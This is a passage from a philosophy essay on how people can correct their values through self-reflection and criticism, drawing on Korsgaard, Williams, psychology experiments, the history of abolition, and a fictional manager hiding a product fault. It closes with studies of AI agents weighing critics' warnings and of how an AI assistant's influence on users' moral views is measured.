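Korsgaard thinks people take reasons to be private because they imagine that reflection is private. Her argument against this view borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose I use the sign "S" for a sensation that nobody else could understand. If the only test of whether I am using "S" correctly is that I feel like saying it, I can never use it wrongly, so it means nothing. Korsgaard concludes that meaning requires one party to lay down how to use a word and another who can follow or break that rule. Reasons have a similar structure, because to call something a reason is to say that someone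 should act on it, and that person may fail to.

But Korsgaard accepts that the two parties can be parts of a single person, the self that thinks and the self that acts. She also accepts that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that I could not communicate to anyone. The parallel conclusion is that nobody can have a reason that others could not in principle understand. Wholehearted Mara can agree, because Tom understands exactly why she hid the fault. He could even grant that saving the firm gives her a reason, without having any reason to help her.

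Korsgaard also argues from how hard it is to ignore people. If people speak a language you know, you can't hear it as mere noise. If someone tells you to picture a yellow spot, you will. If someone calls your name and you keep walking, you are now ignoring them, and you will probably feel like calling back that you are late. Korsgaard says the caller has given you a reason to stop, though you may have better reasons to go on.

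This describes well how a critic can intrude on someone's thoughts. Once Mara has considered Tom's question, she can't easily go back to not having considered it. But as Korsgaard's imagined egoist replies, the intrusion may show only that people are susceptible to each other's pressure. Korsgaard is more cautious in a footnote, where she says that other people's demands, like our own inclinations, automatically come up as *candidates* for being reasons. On Korsgaard's theory, Mara can consider an inclination and reject it, so she could presumably do the same with Tom's demand.

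Korsgaard answers the egoist with an argument from Thomas Nagel. Suppose Mara is hurting Tom, and he asks how she would like it if someone did the same to her. Korsgaard expects her to realise that she would resent it, and that her resentment would imply that the other person ought to stop because he is hurting *someone*. Tom is someone too, so Mara has the same reason to stop. She could escape this conclusion only by saying that her own pain would be terrible because she is special. Korsgaard thinks that nobody who understands Tom's question can really say this, because to hear his words as words is already to acknowledge that he is someone, just as she is.

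Understanding a person seems to require less than that. A poker player has to work out what her opponent wants and believes, but she uses that knowledge to take his money. Wholehearted Mara can understand Tom's letter, recognise that he has reasons of his own, and still forward it to her lawyer.

The argument works better on someone who feels resentment. If Mara thinks the valve supplier *wronged* her by hiding a defect, and did not just outwit her, she is relying on a principle that seems to protect Tom as well, so Tom has found a conflict in her values. Since most people resent it when others harm them, the argument may be powerful in practice, but it depends on how Mara feels about the supplier. If she thinks the supplier was entitled to try hiding the defect, understanding English will not commit her to anything more.

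Korsgaard also describes a student and a teacher looking for a time to meet. They seem to reason together towards a single decision, and it would be strange to say that each consults private reasons and announces the result. The example shows that people can share reasons. But the student and teacher both want to find a time, whereas Tom and Wholehearted Mara have no common aim of this kind.

Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, proposes another way for morality to depend on people without depending on each person separately. On this view, people create moral authority together by recognising each other and granting each other the standing to make claims. Like Williams's mechanism, the view draws on our concern for other people's respect. It can explain why Tom's complaint has authority for a manager who accepts that she is accountable to her customers.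 Its implications for a manager who grants them no such standing are less clear.

### Criticising Wholehearted Mara

If Tom writes to Wholehearted Mara, most of what he can offer does not help. She may use his metal guard if it is cheaper than the lawsuits she expects. She has no concern for her customers that could conflict with her loyalty. She can learn what "gaslighting" means and use the word correctly, perhaps to train new staff to do it. If he asks how many burns would be too many, she can give him the number at which a recall would cost less than the lawsuits.

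Meeting Tom might be different. If an afternoon with him would make her care about his hand, we could say either that she already has a reason to warn him and needs a more vivid view to see it, or that the afternoon would convert her. Williams draws no sharp line between deliberation and conversion, so his account may not settle which description is right. If she regards sympathy as a weakness, she may refuse to meet him for that reason.

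She might also respect a rival manufacturer whose heaters she has always admired. If the rival told her that hiding the fault was shabby, she might mind because she wants the firm to deserve the admiration of people who know the trade. The rival would then have given her a reason that Tom could not. If she cares only about the firm's profits and survival, the rival's criticism gives her no reason either, and she is what Tsai calls "the hard case", someone with no concern that a critic's blame could appeal to.

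*Why Blame?* quotes Williams on a similar case, in which a man neglects his wife and has no motivation to care about her, but we may think we can blame him anyway. Williams thinks we can still sensibly say plenty to such people. Tom can tell Mara that she is cruel and selfish, and that things would be better if she changed. If he is an expressivist, he can also say that she had a reason to warn him. But Williams thinks Tom is bluffing if he accuses her of being irrational while admitting that nothing she cares about would lead her to agree.

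Bagley argues that it makes little sense to keep addressing blame to a person like this, because it leaves the victim waiting for recognition that will never come. Tom can address his blame to other people instead, by warning other customers or going to the newspapers. If enough customers return their heaters, Wholehearted Mara will have a reason to order a recall, but it will be the same kind of reason that a rise in her insurance premiums would give her.

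## What experiments and the history of abolition show

Few people are as single-minded as Wholehearted Mara, so most could in principle learn something by examining their values or listening to a critic. How much they do learn is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have studied what people know about their own moral views and what happens when somebody challenges them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used the history of slavery to argue that powerful people seldom correct themselves just by thinking.

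None of this evidence shows directly whether a change in values was a correction. Experimenters can find out whether people changed their answers and for how long, but they rarely ask whether those people had any standard by which the change was an improvement. How long a change lasted is weak evidence that it was a correction, since people can also keep a mistaken view for life.

### Defending the opposite view

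Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a short survey about moral questions. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

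People rated statements printed on a slip of paper that was lightly glued to the first page on a clipboard. When they folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering a second set of statements, some with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out three answers and explain them. Two of the three now meant the reverse of what the person had intended. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should. The experimenter also put each answer into words to make sure people understood what they seemed to have said.

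Participants could easily correct a reversed answer without embarrassment, since anyone can misread a question. They noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues straight away, and a few said afterwards that something had felt wrong. But 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. For the second figure, Hall and colleagues gave the transcripts to three raters who did not know the original answers, and counted a case only if all three agreed.

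Some of the people who missed a reversal had given strong answers. The missed reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, and people missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else. Politically active people noticed more reversals when the survey was about current issues than when it was about principles, perhaps because they had argued about those issues before.

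Missing a reversal doesn't seem to show that someone had no real view to begin with. People were relying on a form they had just filled in themselves, which is normally sensible, and they could have held a view and still failed to notice the switch. Hall and colleagues are also reluctant to conclude that these people had no real views, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have none on the most visible moral issues of the day.

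It is more worrying that people so easily gave fluent and apparently sincere reasons for a view they had rejected a few minutes earlier. This suggests that explaining a value well is poor evidence that the explanation is true. When Divided Mara tells herself why the firm comes first, she may be making up a case for whatever position she thinks she holds. But her loyalty has shaped twenty years of her life, and it is hard to imagine a slip of paper reversing it. The experiment tested opinions about survey statements, which may be much less settled than what people love.

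Some evidence for this difference comes from Argentina. In a similar Swedish experiment, reversing people's political answers had also shifted how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried to repeat this before the 2015 presidential election. They first interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed only 40 per cent of the reversed answers. The interviewers then added up the falsified answers and told each person that the total favoured the other candidate, but none of those who had named a candidate changed their vote.

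An online version, which 3,106 people finished, had similar results. People left 55 per cent of the reversed answers uncorrected, but only 5 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of a control group with unaltered answers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The trick misled people about particular opinions but did not change which side they supported. In the interviews, they mostly explained this by saying that they had strong feelings against the other party or that the questions had missed what they believed. Frankfurt could say they had found that they could not bring themselves to switch sides. Their party loyalty was harder to change than their opinions, but that doesn't show it was better founded.

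Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in reversed answers than in their real ones, even when they did not correct the reversal. They call this unconscious detection. If they are right, a vague unease can be a better guide to what someone thinks than the reasons she gives, and Divided Mara should take her unease seriously. But reversed answers in the online survey always appeared just past the middle of the scale, and people may be less confident in any answer near the middle, reversed or not.

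### Seeing bias in other people

Blackburn thought it would be smug to exempt himself from the defects he saw in other people's moral thinking. Many people would agree with him in general and still exempt themselves in each case. Psychologists call this the "bias blind spot", a tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people viewed others but not themselves as biased by beliefs they already held. It suggests that someone can accept that she isn't immune to bias in general and still think she is unbiased in the situation she is assessing.

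In both experiments in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, the tendency appeared in children as young as seven, who rated other people as more likely than themselves to act in biased ways. They showed little or no such gap for neutral behaviour, so they did not just think of themselves as different in every respect. The proposed explanation is an "introspection illusion", in which people look for bias in their own thoughts and find none because it often works outside awareness. Divided Mara might ask herself whether loyalty is distorting how she treats complaints and feel reassured when she finds no intention to be unfair, but she would learn more by counting the letters she hasn't opened.

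Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. Scientists who answered the survey in *Biases in ecological research* thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than others' studies in their field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. Some may have been right about their own work, but scientists cannot all be less biased than their colleagues.

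Research on a related effect suggests a remedy, which is to judge oneself and someone else together. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* describes three attempts to replicate a 2010 finding by Pronin and Kugler that people think their own decisions and lives are less predictable than other people's. The effect appeared again but was considerably smaller than in the original study. It became much weaker or disappeared when the same people rated both themselves and someone else.

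If the bias blind spot works in the same way, people could reduce it by making the comparison deliberately. Mara could do this without a critic by asking whether she would judge herself as she would judge a competitor who kept a complaints file shut. However, the scientists rated both their own studies and other people's in a single survey and still favoured themselves, so the comparison may not be enough.

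Some psychologists and philosophers have concluded from findings about unconscious influences that self-examination does little to make someone a better person. Mejia-Rivas (2016), in *Ethical Development and the Varieties of Self-Knowledge*, replies that they treat self-knowledge as collecting information. A psychologist might convince Mara from her behavior that she is ashamed of hiding the fault, and she might accept this as she would a diagnosis. She would know her shame in a different way if she could express it herself by saying "I am ashamed of this", and in a third way if she could consider whether there was something to be ashamed of and make up her mind accordingly. Mejia-Rivas argues that people need both of these abilities, because expressing their attitudes brings hidden patterns of thought into the open, and making up their minds lets them change those patterns for reasons.

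This seems right about why self-knowledge matters for revising one's values, but being able to make up one's mind does not guarantee doing it well. The people in the park also spoke for themselves and considered reasons, and many of them still defended what they had just rejected.

### Showing people their own rankings

In 1966, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach began a series of experiments at Michigan State University on what happens when someone points out another person's inconsistency. He thought that people often have values that conflict with how they see themselves without noticing, and that those who noticed would become dissatisfied with themselves and change.

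Students first ranked eighteen values, including freedom and equality, in order of importance. The experimenter then showed them how other students had ranked the same values. In one set of figures, students who had demonstrated for civil rights ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth, while students unsympathetic to civil rights ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that the second group cared a great deal about their own freedom but were indifferent to other people's. Students who went through this procedure later ranked both values higher and were more favourable to civil rights. Hollen notes that earlier studies had found that changes in people's value rankings could last for a year or more.

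McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, tried to find out which part of the procedure changed students' values. He tested 300 students and, three weeks later, randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four treatments. One treatment showed students their own rankings and their peers' rankings, and gave them the experimenter's interpretation. The other three each left out one of these. Four weeks later, McLellan tested the students again. The group that had not seen their peers' rankings did not significantly change their rankings of freedom or equality, and neither did the group that had not heard the interpretation.

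He had expected this because he thought that people already know their own preferences, so they don't need to see them again, but avoid facing an inconsistency unless somebody spells it out. If so, reflection can fail even when a person has all the relevant information. This would support the idea that Tom can help Divided Mara by pointing out a conflict between things she already knows.

A less flattering explanation is that the students wanted to be like the peers the experimenter seemed to approve of. McLellan thinks his results show that suggestion alone can't easily produce even the appearance of a change in values. But each procedure that failed lacked something that would have made the suggestion persuasive, so the failures don't rule this explanation out.

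It is also unclear whether Rokeach had found an inconsistency at all. A student can value freedom for everyone and still rank equality low, perhaps because he takes "equality" to mean equal incomes. The experimenter's interpretation is less flattering. If it is accurate, and the student already thinks that people shouldn't care only about their own freedom, his later change is a correction. If it is inaccurate, he may have changed his ranking to escape an unfair charge. The procedure's effect also depended on the topic. When the message was about labour unions instead of civil rights, students changed no more than a control group did.

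A ranking may not measure what Frankfurt means by caring, either. Bardi and Goodwin say in *Dual Route to value change* that values involve some choice, because people may decide how important a value is to them. A student who moves equality up three places may have decided to give it more weight without loving it any more than before. Hollen found that a persuasive message made students rank "a world of beauty" higher, and that the effect had grown slightly a month later. The students may have been right to value beauty more, but the fact that the change lasted doesn't show that they were.

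McLellan also scored the students on Lawrence Kohlberg's test of moral reasoning. The students with the highest scores had the most stable values, and their values were more alike than those of lower-scoring students. This result is more hopeful than that of Freivogel's computer models, in which careful reflection often made agents' values diverge. But all the students attended the same American university, and they may have learned similar values along with the style of reasoning that scores well on the test.

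### Drawing people out

Rokeach's experimenters told people what was wrong with their values, whereas counsellors who use motivational interviewing try to get clients to say it themselves. The psychologist William Miller began to develop the method in the 1980s for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks what the client likes and dislikes about drinking, listens for any reason she gives for cutting down, and repeats it back to her. Counsellors avoid arguing for change, because a client who is unsure about changing will probably respond by arguing against it.

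In 2010, Brad Lundahl and colleagues combined the results of 119 studies of motivational interviewing, covering drinking, smoking, diet and other behaviour. Compared with weak alternatives, such as a leaflet or a waiting list, motivational interviewing had an advantage of 0.28 standard deviations, which means that the average client did better than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Compared with other specific treatments, the advantage was only 0.09 and was not statistically significant. So the method seems to help, but the studies don't show that drawing out ambivalence works better than other ways of helping people change.

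The client's change is plausibly a correction because the reasons for it come from her. If she minded losing her friends before she met the counsellor, and drinking was driving them away, then she is improving by a standard she already held. But the counsellor chooses which of her remarks to repeat. A counsellor who worked for the firm could draw out Divided Mara's reasons for silence just as patiently, and those reasons would also be Mara's own.

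Deep canvassing applies a similar approach to political attitudes. Canvassers go door to door, listen without judging, and exchange personal stories with voters. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked with some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and asked them to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different. They talked with the others about recycling. Three months later, the first group was still less prejudiced than the second, and was more supportive of a law against discrimination even after hearing arguments against it. The experiment was especially important because Broockman and Kalla had helped expose serious problems in an earlier study of such canvassing, which the journal *Science* then retracted.

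The two researchers later ran three larger experiments with a total of 6,869 voters. In one, canvassers who only gave arguments about immigration had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters without judging them, voters' attitudes to immigrants improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. This effect is small, putting the average voter ahead of only about 53 per cent of the comparison group, though a few people could have changed a lot.

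The canvassers' question about being judged resembles Nagel's question about how you would like the same treatment, and it may have worked by appealing to voters' own resentment. Voters may also simply have liked the canvasser. A different canvasser could tell sympathetic stories about people whom immigrants had robbed. If those stories moved voters the other way by 0.08 standard deviations for four months, the experiment would look equally successful, but at most one of the two changes would be a correction by any given voter's standards.

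### Slavery and the people it harmed

A voter who dislikes what a canvasser says can close the door. Anderson thinks that powerful people can usually also refuse to listen to those they wrong, and that this is why reflection and polite argument seldom correct them.

One of Anderson's examples is John Newton, a clergyman who had captained a slave ship. According to the Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*, Newton admitted in a 1788 pamphlet that he had found the trade "disagreeable" but had felt no moral scruples about it at the time. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says that he was already deeply religious then and that, in Anderson's account, he looked back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

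Even people who opposed slavery could reason badly about it. In a 2018 Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson discusses the eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it so gradually that many people would have remained enslaved for decades. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes how Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use their freedom responsibly. But when he argued for women's rights, he wanted them granted immediately. Anderson takes this difference to show that he was biased. He had the right principle but let himself imagine facts that made it seem less urgent.

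American slaveholders also had answers to the abolitionists' principles. They could accept the Golden Rule but deny that it ruled out slavery, and they claimed that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that many enslaved people escaped to the North, while free workers did not go south to be enslaved. Slaveholders could have worked out the implication themselves, but they had strong motives not to.

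Anderson therefore thinks that the people whom a rule harms have to resist it in practice as well as argue against it. She calls this resistance "contention", which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and rebellion. Through contention, the powerful learn, for instance, how much the people below them object to their treatment, and they suffer consequences if they ignore what they learn. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) adds that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases if everyone affected can take part in trying out new arrangements and interpreting the results. After emancipation, white observers often attributed freed people's refusal to work long hours on plantations to laziness. The freed people were growing their own food and working for themselves, which the same observers admired as independence in white farmers.

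Anderson counts all this as progress because she holds that moral principles are those that people can will together. By that standard, enslaved people's refusal to accept slavery is evidence that it is wrong. An anti-realist can adopt this standard, but it does not bind someone who rejects it. A slaveholder who did not care what enslaved people could accept would see an escape only as a reason to improve his guard, not as evidence against slavery.

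Tam accepts that the British campaign against the slave trade was moral progress but denies that it fits Anderson's account. The campaign began in 1787, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. Most of the people who led it, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano formed their own group, the Sons of Africa, and helped to refute claims that Africans were fit only for slavery, but they were a small minority. Enslaved people in the colonies could not take part directly. They had resisted slavery long before 1787, so their resistance does not explain why the campaign succeeded when it did. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

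Tam also argues that the British public did not need to learn that slavery was wrong. Defenders of the trade in Parliament mostly avoided the moral question and talked about the economy. Tam thinks people tolerated the trade because everyone around them did, and because they believed it helped make Britain prosperous and great. The campaigners changed this by persuading the public that the trade disgraced the nation. Newton may not be a good example of moral learning either, since some historians think he had changed his mind before the campaign began and only later dared to say so.

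The objection is convincing about the campaign of 1787 to 1807 but less so about emancipation, which Parliament did not vote for until 1833. At Christmas 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica began a major uprising. Ryrie argues in *The Baptist War* that pressure for emancipation came from the colonies as well as from Westminster. But even here, Britons' sympathy for other Britons may have mattered. Haigh (2019) studies the connection between the British public's mobilisation against slavery and the persecution of Baptist missionaries, whom planters falsely accused of starting the uprising. Some Britons may have been angrier about the treatment of the missionaries than about that of the rebels.

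Drawing a general law from this history would be unwise, because nobody can rerun it without the petitions or the uprisings. Laws now protect young children and animals, who cannot organise a boycott, so the treatment of a wronged group can improve without that group contesting it. Social movements can also be reactionary as well as progressive, as the University of Bath's summary notes. Anderson herself says that correcting for the biases of power should make us more confident in a moral conclusion, but does not guarantee that it is true.

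If Tam is right, many Britons were in a similar position to Divided Mara. They already thought slavery was wrong and wanted to be proud of their country. The campaigners showed them that they could not satisfy both while supporting the trade, so giving it up was a correction by standards they already held. Enslaved people's testimony could help show this, even though they had no vote and few of them could speak in Britain. The planters are harder to assess. Some may have come to understand what they had done, but a planter who freed people only because Parliament ordered him to had not necessarily changed his values.

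## Which critics to trust

Divided Mara gets conflicting advice. Tom wants a recall. Her father says a loyal daughter would keep quiet, and the firm's lawyer agrees with him. Ruth, a retired safety inspector who knew Mara's grandmother, thinks Mara should at least warn people. Mara can't settle the matter just by being open to criticism, so she has to decide whose criticism to take seriously.

### Choosing critics by the values they challenge

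If Mara judges her advisers by their loyalty to the firm, her father looks wise and Tom looks like a man who wants money. If she judges them by their concern for customers, Tom looks honest and the lawyer looks callous. She could ask someone else which of them to trust, but she would have to choose that person too, and so on. If she always chooses by the values the critics are challenging, she will probably end up with people who agree with her. Wholehearted Mara, for example, trusts people who put the firm first, and they tell her she is right to do the same.

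Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes a similar problem with recognising experts. Someone who knows nothing about plumbing can still judge a plumber by whether the pipe leaks. On a "cognitive island", only experts can recognise other experts, because outsiders have no test of their own and can't borrow one from a related subject. Nguyen thinks morality may be such an island. If so, people with poor moral judgment may choose poor advisers, who then reinforce that judgment. But Nguyen rejects the conclusion that nobody can find good advice on such subjects.

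How hard it is to reach someone who is cut off from other views depends partly on why they are cut off. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes bubbles, which leave out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, from echo chambers, which discredit those voices. If Mara just hasn't met any customers, Tom's letter may be enough to make her think. If her father has taught her for years that people who complain are after money, the letter will seem to prove him right, and more letters like it will too.

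*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) describes the philosopher David Christensen's principle that a person assessing a challenge to one of her beliefs should not rely on the reasoning behind that belief. If we extend the principle to values, Mara can't dismiss Tom for failing to see that the firm comes first, because that is what he disputes. She can still dismiss him if she catches him lying about his burn.

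The principle sets aside only the commitment in dispute, so how much it helps depends on what remains. Divided Mara still has her concern for the customers and her views about honest dealing, while wholehearted Mara has very little left once she sets aside her devotion to the firm.

### Signs of a good critic

A critic's track record is useful if it concerns matters that both sides can check. Suppose Tom said a metal guard would prevent the burns, the lawyer said it wouldn't, and tests proved Tom right. Mara then has some reason to believe Tom's other claims about the heater. Those claims matter for her values because much moral reasoning depends on facts. But being right about guards doesn't show that Tom is right about how to weigh burns against jobs.

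A better record for that purpose would list the criticisms of Mara's values that she resisted at first and later accepted. For example, when Mara was twenty, Ruth may have told her that she was treating her brother like a servant. Mara was furious, but within a few years she agreed, and saw that she had always disliked people who behaved that way. The record should not include every change Mara came to approve of, because the lawyer might then claim credit for hardening her.

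Goodwill is harder to assess. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI system that prompts someone to stand up, either because her vital signs suggest a health risk or mainly because her insurer demands it. The advice is the same, but in the second case she has more reason to wonder what the system will leave out. Similarly, Mara should wonder what the lawyer would say if the firm weren't paying him. But people who wish her well may also spare her feelings, and Tom may tell her the truth because he dislikes her.

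People who have to live with a decision often know things that others don't. Tom knows what the burn was like, and the assembly workers know what losing their jobs would do to them. But both also have a motive to exaggerate. Mara can learn what is at stake from both without letting either decide for her. She should also be wary of an adviser who will be equally comfortable whatever she does.

She can also find out whether a critic will listen to an answer. If she shows Tom the accounts and he asks for guards instead of a recall, his remaining demands probably depend on something other than anger. If her father treats every question as treachery, nothing she says could reveal a mistake in his position, even if there is one. This test suits advisers better than victims, since it would be unfair to ignore an injured customer just because he is tired of arguing.

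None of these signs is neutral, since someone could refuse to care about any of them. But most people accept them when choosing a doctor or a builder, and Wholehearted Mara uses them to choose valve suppliers. She can do that and still deny, without contradicting herself, that anyone has a record worth consulting on whether the firm should come first. Divided Mara can use them to choose between critics without first deciding whether loyalty or concern should win.

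### When a critic should overrule

Even a critic who is usually right should not always prevail. In an invented example, Mara faces a hundred yes-or-no questions about how the firm should treat people. Her first judgment is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ruth is right 80 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so Ruth is equally likely to be wrong whether Mara is right or wrong.

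| | Ruth right | Ruth wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Mara wrong** | 8 | 2 |

Mara and her critic disagree about 26 questions, and Mara is right about 18 of them, or roughly 69 per cent. If she always deferred to the critic, she would be right 80 times in a hundred instead of 90.

Ruth is still useful to Mara. When they agree, they are right 72 times out of 74, so Mara can be more confident about those answers. She can also reconsider the 26 questions they disagree on. If she settled all of them correctly, she would be right 98 times out of 100. She does better by reconsidering than by keeping her first judgments if reconsidering gives the right answer to more than 69 per cent of the disputed questions.

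If we swap the figures, so that Mara is right 80 per cent of the time and Ruth 90, they still disagree about 26 questions, but Ruth is now right about 18 of them. By always giving way, Mara would improve from 80 to 90. More generally, if Mara is right with probability *p* and an independent critic with probability *q*, the chance that Mara is right when they disagree is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

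This is more than a half exactly when *p* is greater than *q*.

This result depends on the critic's mistakes being independent of Mara's. Suppose that Mara is again right about 90 of 100 questions, but consults her brother instead of Ruth. Like Ruth, he is right about 80, but he grew up with the same father as Mara and makes all ten of her mistakes plus ten of his own. They disagree only about the ten questions that he alone gets wrong, and he agrees with her about the ten that she gets wrong. When they agree, they are right 80 times out of 90, or 89 per cent, so his agreement should make her slightly less confident, though it will probably reassure her.

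Agolli shows that a critic's overall record can mislead even more. In the central example, an AI agent examines some software and correctly infers that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. Philosophers call this "epistemic akrasia", which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it.

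Agolli accepts that an agent should give up a conclusion that has drawn a warning if it can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. In an example with 1,000 such conclusions, 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses one for each ill-founded one. It scores −800 if it keeps them all and 0 if it abandons them all.

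Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that appears in 95 of the well-founded cases and only 45 of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal appears, it scores 50. Its self-assessment cannot use this signal but has a different clue, and is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases. Giving the self-assessment a veto would still lower the agent's score from 50 to 37, because the veto would matter only when it rejected a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases.

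The self-assessment does worse in these cases because they are only the ones where the agent and the critic disagree. The agent resists only when it has the signal, which usually means that its reasoning was good. Agolli concludes that criticism should lead the agent to scrutinize a conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. A critic should have a veto only if there is evidence that the veto improves the agent's judgment on the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The criticism is still valuable because 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are ill-founded, compared with only one of the 39 that the self-assessment approves.

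Agolli chose these figures to show what is possible, and acknowledges that no study has yet shown that an existing AI system meets the conditions. People probably don't often meet them either. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whom Agolli discusses, argues that people can't normally respond only to the accurate warnings, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice. Mara may feel certain that Tom is wrong, but the feeling could come from her loyalty. To treat it as evidence that he is wrong, she would need to know how often she has been right when she felt this way and stood her ground.

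Mara doesn't have to settle this before she acts. Agolli points out that a warning may justify postponing an irreversible action even if it doesn't justify changing one's mind. Mara could stop selling the heater for a month while she finds out whether Tom is right, because if he is, every further sale puts another customer at risk.

### What "right" can mean for a value

The calculation about Mara and Ruth assumes that each question has a right answer. We can use Blackburn's test and count an answer as right if it would survive changes that Mara would regard as improvements. Lenman (2015) takes a similar view in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, where he holds that a moral truth is what survives scrutiny, but that its being true does not explain why it survives.

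Ruth's reliability is then how often she gives the answer Mara would reach if Mara read the file, thought about the people in it and made her own values more consistent. Ruth can do this well without sharing Mara's values, as long as she can work out what they imply. A critic who dislikes those values may do that sooner than a friend would.

Nobody can observe what an improved Mara would think, so any figure has to be an estimate from cases that the actual Mara has re-examined more carefully. Some questions will have no right answer in this sense, because she could settle permanently on either side, and these don't count for or against anyone.

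The same critic can also have different track records with different people. If we judge by where Wholehearted Mara's values lead, the lawyer may be nearly always right and Tom nearly always wrong. People can use the arithmetic to work out how to use a critic once they have decided what counts as a mistake.

### Critique and manipulation

A reliable critic may still use bad methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a case in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and might instead charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most accounts define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each fits some of these tactics better than others.

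Asking whether Mara was able to refuse works well as a test for coercion, which *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. If Tom threatens to burn down her house unless she orders a recall, we learn nothing about her values from her agreement. But she could refuse a flatterer without any penalty and still not notice what he is doing. A good argument, on the other hand, may leave her unable to disagree. The test should probably be whether she could have ended the conversation, asked for time or said no without suffering for it.

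Another test is whether the critic engaged Mara's reasons. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Tom's photographs of his hand pass this test if they show what the burn was like, even though they upset her. But the lawyer could also pass it by giving Mara ten true and relevant reasons for silence and leaving out a fact that he knows would change her mind. He would still have manipulated her, even if she reasoned well about what he told her.

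Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence. This covers the lawyer but not nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, are hard to miss. The entry also suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. The view that manipulation is trickery can explain why. On this view, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. If Tom thinks that Mara ought to feel guilty, he isn't tricking her by making her feel guilty.

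*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. One reason to doubt the account is that it depends too much on the manipulator's sincerity. Mara's father may sincerely believe that a daughter should feel sick with shame at the thought of disobeying him, but that doesn't make his use of her shame a fair way to settle whether to order a recall.

We can also ask whether Mara would endorse the change if she learned how it came about. Lenman imagines finding out that he disapproves of your cycling to work only because a hypnotist made him feel disgust at the word "often". He would surely drop the disapproval, or at least stop endorsing it. But he would not stop caring about children if he learned that he cares because humans are mammals who have few young and look after them. So a cause that isn't a reason does not by itself discredit a value. If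 Mara began to listen to Tom only because she wanted his respect, she can acknowledge this and still be glad she listened.

This test seems the most useful of the three because it can catch both the lawyer's omission and the pressure from Mara's father. But a surgeon who implanted wholehearted devotion could also implant gratitude for the operation. So if Mara disapproves when she learns what happened, that is strong evidence that something went wrong, while her approval is weaker evidence that nothing did. Her approval would count for more if she would also have accepted the method beforehand.

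### Moral learning from an AI assistant

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, turned a test like this into instructions that a computer could follow. They examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during a week in December 2025, partly to learn how often the assistant might lead users to make value judgments that were not authentically their own. A version of Claude rated the conversations, and in a validation test more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

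A conversation counted as actual distortion only if a user adopted a value or moral stance from the assistant and later regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. It counted as genuine moral learning if she thought about what the assistant said, made it fit with her other values and felt the new view was her own, even if she had changed her position. The instructions contrast "I've decided" with "you convinced me" and treat disagreement with the assistant along the way as a good sign.

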